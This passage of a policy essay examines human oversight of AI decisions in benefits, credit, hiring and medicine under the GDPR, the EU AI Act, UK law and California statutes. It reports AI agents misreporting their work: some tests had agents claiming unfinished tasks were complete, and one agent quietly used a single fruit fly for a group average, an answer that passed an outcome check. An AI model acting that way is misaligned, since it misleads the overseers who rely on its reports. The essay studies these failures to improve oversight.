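| The agenda left out something that her role required | The person who set the agenda |
| She skipped the inspection or did it carelessly | The same person |
| The system could not turn the agenda into something the agent could follow | The provider of the system |
| The agent departed from the agenda while working | The provider of the system |
| The agenda and the inspection were sound, but harm occurred anyway | The person who set the agenda, without blame |

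More than one of these can apply to the same harm. The person and the provider are then each fully answerable, and neither owes less because the other is also answerable.

Kevin Baum is an author of both this proposal and the argument about Herbert and April, but the two offer victims different things. In 2022 he and his co-authors thought that an answer might not be enough for April and that she should also be able to blame someone. Strict answerability guarantees her an answer but leaves open whether anyone deserves blame. It therefore closes the culpability gap that Matthias found less convincingly than it closes the accountability gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. An answer is still very valuable. The warehouse worker would probably gain more from an honest account by the official who set the quota than from an apology by a caseworker who could not change it.

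The proposal covers one person who directs one or more agents. Baum and colleagues say it needs further work before it applies to institutions or to several people who share oversight, and a benefits agency involves both. But the principle that people answer for harms they had an earlier chance to guard against is easy to extend. At the agency, the analysts and managers had far more opportunity to do this than the caseworker did.

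The proposal also depends on somebody reading the records. Baum and colleagues warn that agendas and inspection schedules can become oversight theatre, which satisfies a regulator without changing anything. They cite tests of working agents in which some reported that a task was complete when it wasn't, so an inspector relying on their reports would have missed the failure. They conclude that an organisation should put off using a system for high-risk work if people can't properly inspect or correct it. An agency that replaced the caseworker's recommendations with an agent and gave her 12 minutes to inspect each batch of its decisions would not meet that standard.

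## How the law tells a human decision from an automated one

A court hearing the warehouse worker's case may well ask whether the caseworker decided his claim at all, because some of his rights depend on the answer. It is unlikely to ask whether she deserves blame.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give her view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Automated decisions based on health data, including those on most disability claims,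 need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Refusing a benefit clearly has a legal effect, so whether Article 22 applies depends on the word "solely". If that word is read literally, the caseworker's signature takes the refusal outside the article, and an agency could avoid all these conditions by paying someone to approve refusals without reviewing them.

European regulators rejected that reading in guidelines they finalised in 2018. A token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The caseworker has the authority and probably the competence, but she did not consider the doctor's letter. Guidelines don't bind courts, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion about Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts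 after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown how qualified they were.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only an outline and argued that the bank alone had made a decision.

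The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either company, because the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA produced the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

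As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks use the scores, in which a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court did not itself investigate how bank staff use them. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the bank made no difference, because staff nearly always followed the score.

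The benefits agency runs its own system, so it can't claim ignorance of how the score was produced, and the Court's worry about a gap has less force. But the question of how strongly the outcome draws on the software's output still applies to the caseworker. She read only the rationale for refusing the warehouse worker, so her decision drew on the output about as strongly as possible. If she had opened the letter and weighed it against the score, the agency would have a good case that she made the decision, even if she had still refused him.

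A lawyer would find it harder to prove strong reliance from statistics. Suppose an official follows 19 out of 20 recommended refusals, or "almost all" of them. A careful official would do the same, because the system is right 95 per cent of the time. The lawyer could distinguish strong reliance from careful review only by looking at what the official did when the recommendation was wrong.

### What the claimant can ask to know

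Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that SCHUFA did not settle how much a person can learn about an automated decision. Under the GDPR, people are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained that phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a case about a customer whom an Austrian mobile operator turned down after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

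The ruling requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

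The word "actually" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. If a language model wrote a 300-word argument for refusing the warehouse worker's claim without access to the feature weights, it would fail this requirement, however clear it was. Two sentences might do better: "The system recorded a walking distance of 200 metres from your form. With 50 metres, it would have recommended granting the claim."

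However, this right comes with automated decisions. If the agency proves that its caseworker really decided the claim, it may no longer have to explain the system under this provision. The claimant would keep his right to see his data, and administrative law in many countries would entitle him to reasons for the refusal. But he could learn less about the software because the caseworker had considered his claim more carefully.

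### Whether Article 22 has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning the right in Article 22 of the GDPR into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It also proposed letting a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. As of late October 2026, these changes have not become law.

In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of these changes from the member states' first compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, appears to restore the wording of a right, but its preamble still says that a company may automate a decision that a human could make.

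The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, and negotiations between the two can't begin before then. A draft report in Parliament largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The proposal and the May draft both keep the word "solely". The change on contracts would matter to banks and phone companies, but not to a benefits agency, which decides claims under legislation.

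### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by what organisations use them for, so applying it mostly doesn't require settling who made a decision. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits, scoring people's credit and selecting job applicants. Developers can avoid the high-risk classification for some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not for systems that profile people, as the agency's does.

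Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice faults. She must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The Act names automation bias as something she must be able to remain aware of, especially where a system makes recommendations for people to decide on. The final Act requires a proper understanding of the relevant capacities and limits, which is less than an earlier draft required. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) lists "full understanding" among that draft's requirements.

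The caseworker can reverse a recommendation with one click, but she would also need to know the reason for the threshold and that the software often misses scanned letters. If the developer knew about the missed letters and never told the agency, this ability to reverse recommendations would not be enough to comply with the Act.

The AI Act's wording on automation bias only requires the developer to make it possible for her to stay aware of the bias, not to show that she resists it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides duties between developers and deployers. The developer could supply a training video and an on-screen warning, but the agency sets the quota of 40. Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked more when they knew the system could make errors, so a warning has some value, but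 it doesn't give her more than 12 minutes.

Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone can enforce the requirement, because proving automation bias means knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, which is often unknown. In the warehouse worker's case, the doctor's letter shows what the right decision was, but the reviewer could still have signed the wrong one out of haste rather than bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for compliance refer to the latest research on automation bias. The standards could then require, for example, a test of whether reviewers notice errors, which developers would have to update as the research changed.

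Under Article 26, the agency, as the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include time, but the Act doesn't say how much. The agency must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide their claims. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. The warehouse worker won his appeal after eight months, so an agency that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the record of what the caseworker saw.

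The Act sets a stricter rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, but not for deciding benefit claims. Nobody may act on a biometric match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency would have to explain the main elements of the refusal and the system's role in it. The article doesn't require the decision to be based solely on automated processing, so an official's signature doesn't remove the right. To answer honestly, the agency would have to say that the system recommended refusal, a language model wrote the reasons, and an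 official adopted them without opening the letter. Article 86 therefore fills much of the gap that the GDPR leaves when a person makes the decision.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the member states adopted amendments on 29 June. The amendments took effect in July and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Public authorities may have longer for systems they already use, since the original Act gave them until August 2030. The timing of Article 86 is less certain because it is in a separate chapter on remedies. In practice, a claimant could hardly rely on a right concerning high-risk systems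 before the rules that define them apply.

### A checklist or an experiment

In *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) ask how to check that human oversight is effective. An inspector could use a checklist, which is cheap but may not show whether the oversight works, or run an experiment on the overseers, which is expensive and produces results that apply only to their workplace.

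The benefits agency would do well on a checklist because its caseworkers have training, authority, a warning about automation bias and an override button. An inspector using the same checklist would also pass an office that had these safeguards but where everyone signed decisions without reading them.

An experiment would have to measure how many wrong recommendations the caseworker catches. To see her handle 30 wrong recommendations, an inspector would need about 600 ordinary claims, or 15 days of her work. Somebody would also have to decide each claim again carefully, which would take 300 hours at half an hour per claim. Planting errors would take much less work. With either method, the inspector could tell a caseworker who catches 40 per cent of errors (12 of the 30) from one who catches 10 per cent (3), but the Act doesn't set a minimum rate. The result also might not hold after the next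 software update.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes a further tension for AI agents. The Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy, so the systems that are hardest to supervise need the most supervision.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

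Organisations can now automate most important decisions if they tell people, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for health data, so the test for whether a decision is human or automated matters a great deal in disability claims. British benefits law already allowed some automation under the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make the minister's decisions as long as an official is responsible for operating it.

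The ICO's guidance on AI says that reviewers must weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available data and have real influence on the result. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. This test is better than a rule about agreement rates because a careful official who often agrees with the system can defend her decisions by showing which pages she read and what she made of them. A record that a caseworker had the system's rationale open doesn't show that they assessed it.

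Her 12 minutes alone would not be enough to determine whether the decision was human or automated. A simple claim may take five minutes and a complicated one an hour, so a reviewer who spends exactly 12 minutes on each is probably working to a set time limit.

### Doctors and managers in California

California has a stricter rule for health insurers. Under a 2024 law, SB 1120, AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can decide what is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The insurer's tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, as critics say nH Predict does. AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, bars hospitals and clinics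 from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

The insurance rule specifies who must decide and what that person must look at. To show compliance, an insurer should be able to produce notes in which the doctor discusses the individual patient's condition, and a log showing that she opened the patient's records. A high override rate would add little evidence of compliance, because it doesn't show that the doctor considered this patient. A very short time per case would be strong evidence against the insurer.

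Another September law, SB 947 (the "No Robo Bosses Act"), covers dismissal and discipline at work from 1 July 2027. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer can't use output that that person cannot corroborate or finds "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". The employee must then receive a written notice which, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the result.

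Requiring corroboration is useful because a reviewer has to find evidence, not just agree with the system. Under SB 947, a manager who dismisses a driver over a low customer rating has to find something that supports the rating, such as a witness or a personnel file. But the law also accepts the data that the system used. If the same rule applied to benefits, the caseworker could corroborate "200 metres" by finding 200 metres on the claim form, and would still miss the letter. The best evidence would be a document or interview that the system had not used.

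The law doesn't define "primarily". An employer that admits relying primarily on a score has to corroborate the score and notify the employee, but it has neither duty if it claims the score was only one factor. Employers therefore have a reason to play down their reliance, and employees may need records of past decisions to prove otherwise.

SB 947 is narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which also covered hiring and promotion, so it would not help April, the applicant Herbert rejected. Separate rules from California's privacy regulator might help her. Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* reports that they apply to businesses' automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Under the rules, a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the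 authority to change the decision. Herbert could meet all three conditions if he reads April's application himself, but he fails at least the second if he simply accepts the system's list.

### Evidence that a person decided

| Rule | Question | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Did the outcome draw strongly on the output? | What the reviewer does when the file contradicts a recommendation |
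| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Could the reviewer notice errors and act on them? | Her training, her time per case, and tests with planted errors |
| UK Act of 2025 | Was her involvement meaningful? | Her authority, a log of the pages she opened, and her own reasons |
| California's insurance rule | Did a qualified professional consider this patient? | Clinical notes, access to the records, and time per case |
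| California's SB 947 | Did a person corroborate the output? | Support from a source the system did not use |

An organisation could give a misleading answer by relying on any one of these measures. Time per case can prove that a reviewer did not read a file, but it can't prove that she did. A log may add detail, such as that she opened page 31 for four seconds. Override rates can mislead because a reviewer could roll a die to decide when to override. Written authority can mislead because a manager may reverse the reviewer's overrides. A court should therefore ask what reasons she gave for her overrides and how many of them were left in place.

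Together they are much more convincing. Suppose the agency's records show that she opened the unused pages in most recommended refusals, took longer over complicated claims, and overrode about one refusal in 20, usually citing a page. Suppose they also show that managers let her overrides stand. It would then be hard to argue that the software decided those claims. The agency has to collect these records at the time, because nobody will remember one refusal out of 40 eight months later.

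### Who pays when the advice is wrong

The warehouse worker's appeal gets him the benefit he should have had, and the software's error doesn't excuse the agency. If the refusal broke Article 22, he could also claim compensation under the GDPR for financial loss or distress. The CJEU requires proof of actual damage, but the damage doesn't have to be serious. The agency would have to pay unless it could prove it was in no way responsible. If the caseworker really had decided the claim, however badly, the worker couldn't use Article 22, though he might still complain that the agency had held inaccurate data about him.

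Liability is clearer in medicine, because mistakes there cause physical injury. Suppose an AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a patient with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. If the doctor follows the advice and the patient bleeds, a court hearing a negligence claim will ask whether a competent doctor with the same information would have prescribed that dose. That information includes the AI's recommendation, but the doctor still has a duty to use her own judgement. If she was negligent, the hospital that employs her will usually pay.

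The developer may have to pay too. A new EU directive on product liability applies to software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. One wrong recommendation doesn't make a system defective, since no diagnostic tool is always right. If the system is defective, the developer can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the doctor should have caught the error. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone who had wrongly lost a benefit.

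| What the doctor does | Advice | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it | Wrong | The hospital if she was negligent, and the developer if the system was defective |
| Rejects it | Right | The hospital if she was negligent |
| Rejects it | Wrong | Usually nobody, unless her own choice was negligent and caused harm |

Doctors who reject correct advice from an AI system are not automatically negligent. In England, a doctor has a defence if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported her choice and that opinion has a logical basis. Because the guidelines don't settle how to treat this patient, she could probably defend either course if she had recorded her reasons. If good systems become part of normal practice, rejecting their advice may become harder to defend, since fewer responsible doctors would do so.

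The rules also give hospitals a financial reason to prefer that doctors follow the advice. Suppose an injury costs €100,000, and the developer would bear half if the doctor had followed wrong advice but nothing if the doctor had rejected correct advice. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong. If every mistake led to a successful claim, following the advice would cost the hospital €50,000 × p on average, and rejecting it would cost €100,000 × (1 − p). Rejecting would be cheaper only if p were above two-thirds. Real claims are much less certain, and a hospital's contract with the developer may remove this incentive by making the hospital bear the whole cost in both cases.

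A California law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and fault, or argue that somebody else was responsible. The EU considered rules to help victims prove fault when AI was involved, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. National negligence law therefore still decides most claims against the people and organisations that use these systems.

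## Who should choose which judgements are handed to AI

By the time the caseworker opened the warehouse worker's claim, other people had made most of the choices that led to its refusal. They had decided what the system predicts, the score below which it recommends refusal, how many claims she has to finish in a day, and what happens when she disagrees with a recommendation.

The agency wants to know who is entitled to the benefit. The developer had no record of that, so it trained the system on what earlier caseworkers had decided. If those caseworkers were too hard on people with back pain, the system will be too, and it will still look accurate to anyone who compares it with past decisions. Training it only on decisions that survived an appeal would have favoured different claimants. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes similar substitutions,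 where a predicted cost replaces need and a score replaces merit.

The quota is a budget decision. Suppose the agency has 100 caseworkers and 4,000 claims a day. Giving each claim 24 minutes instead of 12 would take another 100 caseworkers, so a manager who decides not to hire them also limits how carefully caseworkers can read each file.

Managers also decide what consequences people face for overriding the AI. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) quotes the journalist Todd Feathers's description of Nevada's plan, in which the department investigates the discrepancy whenever a referee revises the AI's draft. This is a sensible way to find faults in a new system, but it discourages overrides if nobody also investigates cases where the referee accepts the draft unchanged.

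### Moving the threshold

Suppose the scores accurately estimate the chance that a claimant qualifies, and 40 of every 1,000 claims score between 0.40 and 0.50, averaging 0.45. Of these 40 people, 18 qualify and 22 don't. With the threshold at 0.50, the system recommends refusing all of them. If a manager lowers it to 0.40, the system recommends paying all of them, including the warehouse worker, who scored 0.41. The language model would then write 300 words in favour of his claim, using the same facts.

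If the caseworkers sign whatever they receive, the manager has changed 160 outcomes a day, or 40,000 in a year of 250 working days. A caseworker who sees bare recommendations and catches 40 per cent of the errors corrects 20 decisions in every 1,000, while the manager changes 40 in every 1,000 without reviewing any individual case.

The table shows the results per 1,000 claims if caseworkers override nothing. It counts a wrongful refusal as 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

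| Threshold | Wrongly refused | Wrongly paid | Accuracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 62.5 |
| 0.40 | 7 | 47 | 94.6% | 57.5 |

At that ratio the lower threshold is better, although it makes the system slightly less accurate. A manager whose bonus depends on accuracy would keep the threshold at 0.50, and one who has to cut spending would raise it. Statistics can show the effects of each threshold, but deciding how much worse it is to refuse a disabled man than to pay someone who doesn't qualify is a political judgement. In many agencies an analyst probably makes it.

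### From the front desk to the design team

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described this shift long before language models could draft a decision. It follows the office that awarded student grants in the Netherlands, where officials once had a great deal of freedom. Some telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. Officials gave girls less than boys because girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

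The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Whenever it automated one step, it had to standardise the earlier ones. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided without an official's approval. Staff typed in the forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

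Bovens and Zouridis call an office where officials judge each case a street-level bureaucracy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through a computer that leads the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases unless someone complains. The benefits agency is a screen-level bureaucracy.

The officials' discretion moved to the designers and lawyers who turned legislation into software, since they had to decide what the legislation's vague terms meant. In the grants system, they wrote one interpretation of the travel-expenses rules into the program, and an administrative court rejected that interpretation. A designer's misreading of a rule affects every case the system handles, while an official's affects only her own cases.

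Zouridis and Bovens (2020) extend the account to organisations that use data science. When a system learns from old cases, its designers choose the data, the target and the threshold instead of writing most of the rules. A court would find it harder to spot a bad choice among these than a misreading of the law in a program.

Automation did a lot of good, since a program's decisions don't depend on an official seeing who came by car. It also made the rules more rigid. Dutch prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this after automation in 1990. Bovens and Zouridis add that politicians approved the new rules and paid for the computers without openly debating whether they wanted the transformation.

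There are four main proposals for who should decide which judgements are handed to AI, and how. One would reserve certain judgements for humans, and another would make institutions justify each use of AI beforehand. A third would openly automate any judgement that AI makes better than humans do, and the fourth would give the people being judged a share in setting the terms.

### Reserving some judgements for people

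Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the argument that human judgement is so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their argument is most convincing when the judgement is itself a moral response. When a jury convicts someone, his fellow citizens condemn what he did. A prediction of guilt would not do that, even if it were more accurate. A court that takes a child from her parents arguably owes them a judge who understands what losing a child means.

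*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers and rejects four possible grounds for a general right to have a human decide: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving their reasons, the state's duty to reason about each person individually, and wider effects on society.

Huq argues that machines usually make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. He also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. A claimant may find it humiliating to be ranked in a few minutes by a powerful stranger who may simply dislike him. Some people want a human because they hope for mercy, but mercy is a favour, so nobody can have a right to it.

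The interest in giving reasons is harder to dismiss. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check mistakenly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq takes such cases seriously but warns that having a human check every machine decision could introduce more errors than it removes, a problem for which he borrows the term "undue process".

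His example is American criminal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges then grew sharply and almost doubled in some jurisdictions. Sentencing became less consistent but not necessarily worse, because guidelines can be consistently too harsh.

Huq also worries that if people can ask for human review after only one kind of result, the remaining errors will fall unevenly. But a benefits office could do better by reviewing only refusals when wrongful refusals do much more harm than wrongful grants.

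Huq makes exceptions for decisions that involve moral judgement and for those where no measurement captures what matters. These exceptions are broad: even whether a man who can walk 200 metres twice a week has "substantial remaining mobility" is partly a question of what society owes him. Huq's argument therefore defeats a general right to a human decision, but people can still defend human judgement in particular matters if they say which ones and why.

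Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the European right in Article 22 of the GDPR has also failed on every ground, from accuracy to dignity, and wants the law to find other ways to foster human agency.

### Proving in advance that oversight works

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that, on the evidence, people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies rely on. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote his charge that the policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the resulting harm.

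Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the human oversight it promises works. The agency's proposal would then need democratic review and approval.

The benefits agency could meet the second demand by testing its caseworkers on planted errors before the launch, with the real quota and rationales. If they caught only 10 per cent of the errors, the agency could not present the caseworkers as a safeguard. It would have to give them more time, remove the rationales or admit that the system makes the decisions.

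A critic could reply that Green's proposal holds AI to a standard that the old procedure never had to meet. If caseworkers without AI were right in 80 per cent of claims and the system in 95 per cent, the agency would make 800 wrong decisions a day unaided and 200 by following the system. Each day that hearings delayed the system, 600 more people would receive a wrong decision. This is a serious objection to slow approval, but a weaker one to the proposal itself, because the agency could include the comparison in its justification. A short trial should be enough to show an improvement that large.

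Evidence gathered before a launch also goes out of date. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and that they were worse at noticing even obvious mistakes when such a system later made them. Caseworkers might therefore pass a test in their first week and fail it a year later, so any approval should expire unless the agency repeats the test.

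Several American states, including Maryland and Texas, are developing rules for public-sector AI that require system inventories, impact assessments and human review. Spatola calls this real progress but fears that lawmakers will mistake a human's presence for human judgement. He wants them to check whether officials can use their right to override the AI in practice.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for language such as "human in the loop" that makes a system look safe without disclosing what the human does or achieves. They model the word on "greenwashing", making a product sound better for the environment than it is. Humanwashing exaggerates what a person contributes, unlike agency laundering, which exaggerates how neutral or reliable a machine is.

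They trace the loop to diagrams of remotely controlled robots, in which information flows from the robot's sensors to an operator and her instructions flow back to its motors. They argue that decision systems have no such return path. The caseworker's signature sends a letter to the claimant but doesn't change what the system does.

When someone mentions a human in the loop, Wilson and colleagues advise asking whether the person is involved while the system learns or while it decides cases. If it is deciding cases, they also advise asking what effect the person is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence of it. They conclude that the phrase is probably humanwashing if the person has no evident effect.

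Those are good questions to put to an agency. But an agency without evidence may never have measured the effect, which is negligent but different from trying to look good. The questions also matter more than the complaint about the metaphor. If the agency retrained the system on the caseworker's overrides, the loop would be real, but she could still miss most of the errors.

### Automating openly

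If a system judges better than the people who check it, an agency could stop presenting those people as the decision-makers. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes Huq's alternative as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Huq calls it a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also have to respect privacy, equality and due process.

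Bovens and Zouridis offer some support for this in a footnote. They cite a Dutch study from 2000 in which officials made most of their errors where an expert system gave them incomplete support, because they relied on it too heavily. They suggest that screen-level bureaucracy, in which an official and a computer share the decision, may be the worst of their three options, behind leaving the decision to either one alone.

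The caseworker's signature did little to help the warehouse worker, who would have had to appeal with or without it. If the agency had told him that software had refused him and nobody had read his doctor's letter, he would have known to send the letter again, and the agency could not have blamed a caseworker.

Automation would free a lot of time too. At 12 minutes a claim, the 100 caseworkers spend 800 hours a day on review. Suppose as many claims score just above the threshold as just below it, so that 80 in every 1,000 fall between 0.40 and 0.60. If the caseworkers reviewed only those 320 claims a day, they could spend two and a half hours on each.

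But 14 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 claims would fall outside that range, including seven wrongful refusals. Across the whole agency, the system would confidently and wrongly refuse 28 people a day. Holding the deployer responsible helps them only if somebody discovers the mistake. If one in ten appealed, about 25 a day would go without money they were entitled to. An agency that automates openly should therefore have people re-examine a random sample of confident refusals, and pay anyone they find was wrongly refused without waiting for an appeal.

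### Accurate but inaccessible decisions

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that a public procedure needs more than good results to be legitimate. The people it coerces should also be able to understand it and take part in it. His worry would therefore apply even to a system that made no mistakes. He compares government by algorithm to rule by an expert elite, which might decide well but for reasons other people could not assess.

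Some detailed explanations help with Danaher's worry by showing the warehouse worker a fact he can correct. But an unfaithful explanation leaves the procedure as inaccessible to him as before, and may make it seem accessible.

Even a faithful explanation of one refusal doesn't show him why the threshold is 0.50 or who chose it. Bovens and Zouridis proposed publishing the forms, decision trees and checklists that an agency uses, so that citizens and interest groups could challenge the choices behind them. That would do more to address Danaher's worry than any number of individual explanations. Publication works best for written rules. A model with millions of learned weights has no decision tree to publish, and an agency that wants to publish one may have to accept a simpler and perhaps less accurate model.

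Huq would answer that human decisions are about as opaque as machine ones, and that a defendant who can't follow criminal procedure faces a black box too. This is a fair point about individuals, since most people can't follow the tax code either. But lawyers, journalists and members of parliament can read the code on their behalf and campaign to change it. Danaher's demand is most reasonable if it is for that kind of access. An agency could meet it by letting independent people examine the system and publish their findings, without making every claimant understand the model.

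### Giving claimants a say

The warehouse worker's trouble began with a form that asked how far he could walk but left no space to say how often. A few claimants whose conditions vary from day to day could probably have pointed this out quickly. They would also have been harmed by the mistake, which is a reason to consult them even on matters where they have no special knowledge.

Ji's argument indirectly supports giving them a say. It is mainly about life-shaping choices, such as a student choosing a career with the help of AI. Ji uses the term "illusion of opting" for cases where a person can seem to choose freely although the system has already shaped which futures look realistic. Two of Ji's criticisms also apply to a benefit claimant, even though he isn't choosing a way of life. The first is that research on human oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system and neglects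 the person she judges. The second is that schemes that help people reverse a decision usually start after someone else has fixed the target. If the agency tells the man that 50 metres would have qualified, he knows how to meet the test but still can't ask why it measures distance.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for whole systems. Bovens and Zouridis suggest panels of clients to review a system's results, and hardship clauses for circumstances that its rules don't cover.

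Public involvement can also make decisions worse. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to human judgement, which found far fewer defective pipes. Ji cites warnings that participation may also merely legitimize a system if the participants gain no authority over it.

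Claimants should have the most influence on the questions they know best, such as how the form should be worded and how much harm a late or mistaken refusal does. Elected politicians should set the threshold, because it weighs claimants' losses against other people's money, and they should publish the ratio of harms behind it. Bovens and Zouridis proposed something similar, a review for parliament of the policy choices involved in programming a new law, before the law takes effect. If Flint had published both success rates, it could still have let residents choose, and they would have known how many bad pipes their choice would leave in the ground.

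### One fly in place of the group

With AI agents, people make more of their choices before the work starts. Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do its ordinary work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, their report for the research institute Data & Society, they argue that people who use agents hand over discretion as well as tasks, because the agent also decides how to do the work.

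In one test, an AI agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance that fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's method. An AI agent handling benefits claims could similarly refuse a claim correctly without opening the doctor's letter, and someone who checked only the outcome wouldn't know.

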